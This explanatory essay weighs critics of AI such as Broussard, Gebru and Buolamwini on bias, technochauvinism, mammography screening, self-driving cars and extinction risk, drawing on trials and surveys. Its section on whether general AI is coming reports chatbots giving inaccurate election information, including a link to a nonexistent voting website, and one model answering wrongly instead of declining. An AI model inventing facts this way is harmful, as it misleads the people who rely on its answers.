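| New Jim Code (Benjamin) | Racism behind a neutral or progressive appearance | Every stage, from the first idea | Refuse harmful systems and build liberating ones |
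| Digital poorhouse (Eubanks) | Punitive attitudes to poor people | Delivery of public services | Change how the country treats poverty |
| Coded gaze (Buolamwini) | The priorities and prejudices of builders | Choice of data and tests | Test on every group and restrict harmful uses |
| Technochauvinism (Broussard) | The assumption that a computer is better | Before anyone builds or buys | Compare the computer with other tools |

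Suppose a school buys software that predicts its students' final grades. Auditors find it equally accurate for every group, the company publishes the code, and students can appeal. O'Neil's and Buolamwini's terms no longer fit very well, but one can still ask why a teacher needs the prediction. Broussard told MIT Technology Review that predicting grades is the opposite of what she wants in her classroom, because she wants to believe that students can change. She also rejected the idea that people should use AI for everything once its bias is fixed.

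Technochauvinism differs from the other terms because it concerns the decision to use a computer at all. A company can answer a complaint about bias by improving its product, as Microsoft did after "Gender Shades". Better accuracy answers Broussard's objection only if it makes the product better than the alternatives, which may include doing nothing.

This difference lies more in the terms than in the critics' views. Eubanks, Benjamin and Buolamwini all think that some systems should not exist, and Broussard is "very optimistic" about auditing existing systems. Her term also leaves out some problems that theirs cover. An agency can compare its options carefully, choose software for good reasons and still end up with a model that fails darker-skinned women. Because her term covers every needless use of a computer, it puts a pointless app in the same category as a wrongful arrest.

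### Solutionism

Evgeny Morozov made a similar complaint five years before *Artificial Unintelligence*. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he criticized "solutionism", a word he borrowed from architects and urban planners. Solutionists recast complicated social situations as neat problems that a computer can solve, and propose answers before they understand the question. One of his examples is BinCam, an experimental trash can that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook to get them to recycle more. Morozov worried that such gadgets might fail, and also that if they worked, people might recycle to avoid embarrassment and stop thinking about why recycling matters.

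The two ideas overlap a great deal. Broussard tells Marketplace that homelessness calls for houses rather than code, and Morozov could have said the same. Her objection to predicting grades is arguably closer to his idea than to her own rule, because she objects to the task itself and not just to the tool used for it.

"Technochauvinism" is a useful addition when everybody agrees on the problem. Philadelphia's students clearly needed help to pass their tests, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the help must be digital. Morozov's "solutionism" is about how people define a problem, whereas Broussard's term is about how they choose between solutions, which is easier to test. "Chauvinism" also suggests a group that thinks well of itself. Broussard told the Los Angeles Times that the word does "absolutely" have a gendered meaning, and that as a woman of color she had a very different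 experience of the industry from her white male colleagues. These associations make her term more effective than "solutionism" as an insult, though not necessarily more useful as a concept.

### Mammograms

"Technochauvinism" is an insult, so it is easy to misuse. A critic can apply it to any preference for technology, and the accused will have trouble proving that the preference came from evidence. People can also be biased against technology. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often abandon it for a human who makes more mistakes. The rule about using the correct tool is fair to both sides only if somebody finds out which tool works better. Researchers now have much better evidence on two of Broussard's own subjects than she had when she wrote.

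Around the beginning of the pandemic, Broussard learned that she had breast cancer, and noticed in her medical record that an AI had also read her scans. Her surgeon thought this was a waste of time because the cancer was plainly visible. After she recovered, she ran the scans through an open-source program by Krzysztof Geras, a colleague at New York University, to see whether it would find the cancer.

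At first the program found nothing, because Broussard had given it low-resolution color screenshots and it needed sharp black-and-white images. She had to order a CD of the originals by mail and buy a drive to read it. This time the program drew a box around the right area and gave it a malignancy score of 0.213 on a scale from zero to one. She took this to mean a chance of about 20%, but Geras explained that the score was not a percentage and that it was high.

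The experiment illustrates well how such a program works and how far it is from a robot doctor. It is a very weak test of accuracy because it involved one patient, who was known to have cancer. It could not show how many cancers the program misses or how many healthy women it wrongly flags. And the program was right once Broussard had the correct files.

In The Markup's 2023 interview *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, Broussard said that cancer-detection AI had existed since the 1990s and "hasn't gotten good enough to replace doctors yet". She was hopeful about AI that assists doctors, but less so a year later. In *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024), she told Jamie DePolo of Breastcancer.org that some patients could pay $40 extra for an AI reading, which she did not think was worth it.

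The best evidence on assistance comes from a Swedish trial reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI. The software sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

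| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance, but the trial showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, which was what it was mainly designed to test. The gain in cancers found at screening was statistically significant. That gain counts against the surgeon's view that an AI reading is a waste of time, at least for screening in general, where many cancers are less obvious than Broussard's. It is weaker evidence about the $40 reading, because the Swedish trial also used the software to set how many radiologists read each scan.

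The trial did not test AI alone, so it does not contradict what Broussard said about replacing doctors. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that AI is ready to be a second reader and to sort scans, but not to replace the radiologist. In nine studies of AI working alone, the software found about 73% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of women without cancer, which means 76 of every 1,000 healthy women would get a false alarm, compared with 15 in the Swedish trial. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different women, and a program can be set to raise fewer alarms but miss more cancers. The review also includes one prospective trial in which AI alone did about as well as the usual reading, so Broussard was sensibly cautious to say "yet".

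"Replace" is also ambiguous. The software cut the Swedish radiologists' screen reading by 44%, but it didn't take over their whole job. Whether hospitals respond by employing fewer radiologists depends partly on how many they have. England began a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

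Broussard also told DePolo that she wants to talk to a doctor, not just find a note in her chart, an objection that no trial of accuracy can answer. This is a strong point about a cancer diagnosis but a weaker one about routine screening, where most women get a normal result and never meet the radiologist anyway.

### Self-driving cars

Broussard's skepticism about self-driving cars has held up less well. She first rode in one in 2007, and writes that it nearly killed her in a Boeing parking lot. In the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, she acknowledges that the technology had improved a lot since then, but says that it still did not work as well as a human brain and that a self-driving school bus is "guaranteed to crash". Heath reports that she called the push for these cars a public health crisis. Her view was understandable at the time, since a self-driving Uber test car killed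 a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, a month before the book went on sale.

The record since then is much better, at least for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Its researchers compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 they had driven more than 127 million miles, and the company put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%.

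Waymo has an interest in these figures, but outsiders can check them because American companies have to report such crashes to the federal government. The figures cannot yet show much about deaths, because human drivers in the United States average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. They also don't cover other companies' cars or places with heavy snow. Waymo's cars still make mistakes that few people would expect. In the fall of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about twenty times, and the company had to recall its software.

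Even so, a reader who relied on the book would have badly underestimated these cars. The error comes from Broussard's argument that computers only do math, so they suit mathematical problems and do badly at those that require people to adapt. Driving in a city requires constant adaptation, and computers now do it well where Waymo operates. Her rule about the correct tool does not depend on this argument and works better without it, since the correct tool can change as the technology improves.

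Glenn Altschuler, in *Meredith Broussard’s ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, a 2018 review for *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, complained that Broussard's animus against technochauvinists "often takes her over the top". He reads her as insisting that self-driving cars will never be safe, a stronger claim than she makes in her introduction. But he is right that she would have been more persuasive if she had examined some of the benefits of digital technology, because her own rule of choosing the correct tool requires considering a tool's benefits as well as its failures.

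The same rule is also a reason to look beyond Waymo's figures, which compare its cars only with human drivers. A city that wants fewer road deaths could also run more buses or lower its speed limits.

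## What they say about general AI and extinction risk

Broussard's doubts about self-driving cars are part of a wider doubt about general AI, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, she calls general AI "the Hollywood version", the kind that might power a robot butler or take over the government. Existing AI is narrow, meaning it is built for particular tasks. She says computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s.

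She was right about what existed in 2018, but her account of the field's history is less reliable. Many researchers had turned to narrower problems after earlier promises failed and funders lost patience, but DeepMind had been working toward general AI since 2010 and OpenAI since 2015.

Broussard also writes that general AI is now called "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence". The philosopher John Haugeland coined that name in 1985 for a method in which programmers give a computer explicit symbols and rules. Programs built this way can be very narrow, as is Broussard's own textbook program, which she adapted from an expert system. Confusing this method with general AI makes the failure of handwritten rules look like the failure of general AI, when researchers could still try other methods, such as training on data.

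In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Lam Thuy Vo, in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer. Then She Ran an Experiment*, asked Broussard about it the next month. Broussard wanted to talk about "real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". One of her examples was an algorithm in Rotterdam that was supposed to detect welfare fraud and, she said, only identified recent immigrants. Her answer is about priorities and leaves open whether the signers were wrong about the risk. In the same interview, she called large language models an impressive scientific achievement and was willing to believe they were useful for something, though she did not yet know what.

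By 2025 she was firmer. When an AI-written summary of her book mentioned technology threatening people's lives, she objected that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". In support, she quoted only her own 2018 remark that the process behind song recommendations should not make anyone expect machines to take over the world. That is fair about song recommendations, but calling AI another technology does not show that it is safe, since nuclear weapons are a technology too.

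She thinks AI is important. According to the podcaster Andrew Keen, she told him that it is dramatically disrupting the world while continuing to spread stupidity and compound inequality.

### "Stochastic parrots" and TESCREAL

Gebru has written much more about general AI than Broussard has, but she began with language models. In 2021 she published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues. According to Democracy Now!'s interview *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google had fired her in 2020 for writing the paper, but Google said she had resigned.

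"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses the dangers of ever larger language models and does not list extinction among them. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words tend to go together, and can then produce fluent sentences. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues argue that it has learned only the form of language, without any connection to what the words are about. Readers supply the meaning, because they are used to fluent sentences coming from somebody who means something. The paper calls such a model a "parrot" because it produces language without meaning anything by it, and "stochastic" because chance plays a part in its choice of words.

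The rest of the paper is about the drawbacks of large models. Training them takes a lot of money and energy. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and contains their prejudices, which the models then repeat, and the datasets are too big to check properly. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues recommended weighing these drawbacks before building a model, and choosing and documenting its training data with care. Their advice would be just as good if the models understood language.

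Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it was a marketing term from the start, because John McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues needed a label for the varied problems in their grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. In her view, programs that play chess, transcribe speech and predict the shapes of proteins are separate systems, and calling them all "AI" creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

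In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build general AI grew out of seven overlapping movements. Torres's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Broadly, many people in these movements hope that technology will transform humanity and give it a vast future. Some of them rank preventing extinction above almost everything else, because extinction would destroy that future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the argument by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the movements' values to Anglo-American eugenics and accuses people building general AI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

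Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It helps explain where some of the ambition and money came from, but is less useful for explaining why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement after long careers in neural network research. An idea's disreputable origins also can't show whether engineers will manage to build general AI.

Gebru and Torres also make a more practical argument. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a research summary by Jaiswal (2025), includes their call for well-scoped systems, which have defined tasks. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays against a list of what it should do, but nobody can write a complete list for a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on the history of eugenics, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it.

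In a November interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru complained about having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist" and then being asked how she knew. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She thinks such warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

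### Buolamwini and the others

In *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini writes that she does not believe AI systems pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents, but she opposes putting AI into weapons because it can kill people without being superintelligent. Faulty pedestrian detection or a false match by the police can also put somebody's life in danger. She considers existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones because they are real, and worries that the hypothetical ones take resources and lawmakers' attention. She also suggests that companies that fear their products could end humanity should show it by not releasing them.

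The main books by O'Neil, Noble, Benjamin and Eubanks are older than the 2023 statement. It would be a mistake to read a position on it into them, or to assume that Broussard and Gebru speak for all seven. Even the three who address the subject directly do not say quite the same things:

| Claim | Broussard | Gebru | Buolamwini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is not coming | Called it imaginary in 2018 | Dismisses "machine gods" | Calls superintelligent systems hypothetical |
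| Talk of it serves companies | Says an air of mystery helps to sell technology | Says it helps companies raise money and keep control | Challenges companies to act on their own warnings |
| It draws attention from present harms | Asks people to center real harms | Contrasts it with climate change | Says it diverts resources and legislation |

Somebody could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

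### Whether general AI is coming

Broussard's evidence about language models comes mostly from their mistakes. Some of them are in the summaries of *Artificial Unintelligence* that Google's NotebookLM wrote for her thesis in October 2024. The book's first chapter describes kindergartners who count the pockets in their classroom every week. The totals are always a bit off, and Broussard uses these "kindergarten pocket data collectors" to make the point that every dataset contains human mistakes. In the summary, the children collected pocket money instead. The footnotes were also wrong and linked to unrelated passages.

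She thinks the error arose because a language model picks the most likely next word, and "pocket money" is a far more common phrase than "pocket data". This is plausible, though she checked it on Google Trends, which measures searches, not the contents of the training data. The error also shows how a fluent summary can be wrong in a way that only someone who knows the book would notice. But she tried only one book on one version of one product, so the trial gives no error rate. She concludes that such models produce "mediocrity, not excellence", but a set of chapter summaries is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

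For the larger election test, in the spring of 2024, Broussard and three people from Proof News, an investigative news startup, designed two long class sessions for her 22 data journalism students. They found that five major chatbots gave inaccurate information about the US presidential election more than half the time. The work took 26 people a combined 320 hours, not counting the time spent developing the software and method.

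In January 2024, election officials and other experts rated more than 130 answers from five AI models and judged 40% harmful and 39% incomplete, according to *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (AI Democracy Projects and Proof News, 2024). In one example, GPT-4 answered that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to a polling place in Texas, where campaign clothing is banned at the polls.

The companies objected that the testers had used the versions meant for software developers. Proof News then put six of the questions to four consumer chatbots and described the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. This time ChatGPT and Claude got the question about the hat right, but Claude also linked to a Nevada voting website that does not exist.

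These tests are good evidence that voters should not have relied on chatbots in 2024, but poor evidence about general AI, because they measure only how well chatbots worked that spring. *VET* (Morris 2026), a framework for analyzing what people say about AI, treats how well AI works and where it is heading as separate questions.

AI has improved enormously since then. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is extremely hard to beat the standard approximate methods even slightly. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes these results in two blog posts, *The Mathocalypse* and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An AI-assisted proof of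 the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, also came in November.

A language model's proof can be correct whether or not the model understands it, so the "parrot" metaphor has turned out to be a bad guide to what these models would be able to do. Its defenders can fairly reply that developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which goes well beyond the imitation of text that the 2021 paper described.

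The distinction between narrow and general AI has also become harder to apply. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with some help from specialized ones. The same family of models writes software and answers questions about history. "Narrow" no longer describes such models well, and their range is hard to reconcile with Bender's description of separate systems.

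AI cannot yet do the full range of human intellectual work, either. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. That was twice the share in March.

Chatbots also still make ordinary errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that when GPT-6.2 Astra could not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining. The rate for one of Google's models was 4%, so this kind of error is not inherent in the technology.

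Broussard was therefore right that these systems make things up, but wrong to treat general AI as a fantasy that the field had abandoned. The proofs are little evidence of whether a general system would endanger humanity, but they make it much harder to dismiss the danger on the grounds that such a system could never exist.

### Whether the talk serves companies

Broussard told Vo that people who make technology like to portray it as mysterious and powerful, partly to persuade others to spend more on it. Gebru told Duran that companies were amplifying their warnings ahead of stock market listings and defense contracts. There is some truth to this. Musk and the other founders of OpenAI presented it as a safer way to develop a dangerous technology, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic on much the same promise. In March 2023 Musk incorporated his own AI company and signed an open letter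 asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems.

But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. AI companies also have an interest in denying the risk of extinction, since fear of it could lead governments to restrict their products. Yann LeCun dismissed such fears while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was also building AI. If companies can profit from either position, their motives are weak evidence about which one is right.

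Safety researchers usually reply that they were worried before there was much to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about the danger in the early 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Many safety researchers also want limits that would cost the companies money, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the whole idea is a sales pitch, but it does not show that companies are sincere when they repeat the warning. Buolamwini's challenge to stop releasing the products is still a reasonable test of their sincerity.

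### Whether it draws attention from present harms

The best evidence on distraction is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

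The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. People thought these harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance.

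Extinction may not even compete very strongly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about it had not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the Hoes and Gilardi study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". People can rate two risks highly in a survey, but a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice, and a legislature has limited time. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They did not follow research budgets or bills over several years, which is where Buolamwini thinks the damage occurs. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term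 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The record on lawmaking is mixed. When Britain held a summit on AI safety in 2023, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and experts complained that it neglected the people AI was already affecting. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers hiring and policing software as well as the systemic risks of the most powerful models. These are only anecdotes. A proper test would compare changes in funding and legislation to address present harms between places where extinction became a political subject and places where it did not.

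Even if talk of extinction takes some attention away, this is a fault only if the risk deserves less attention than it gets. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, applies an ordinary principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. That number is a guess by people with no record of predicting such things, and it could be far too high. But ignoring the risk requires a reason to think it is very small, and the wrongful arrests and denied benefits the critics have documented don't provide one.
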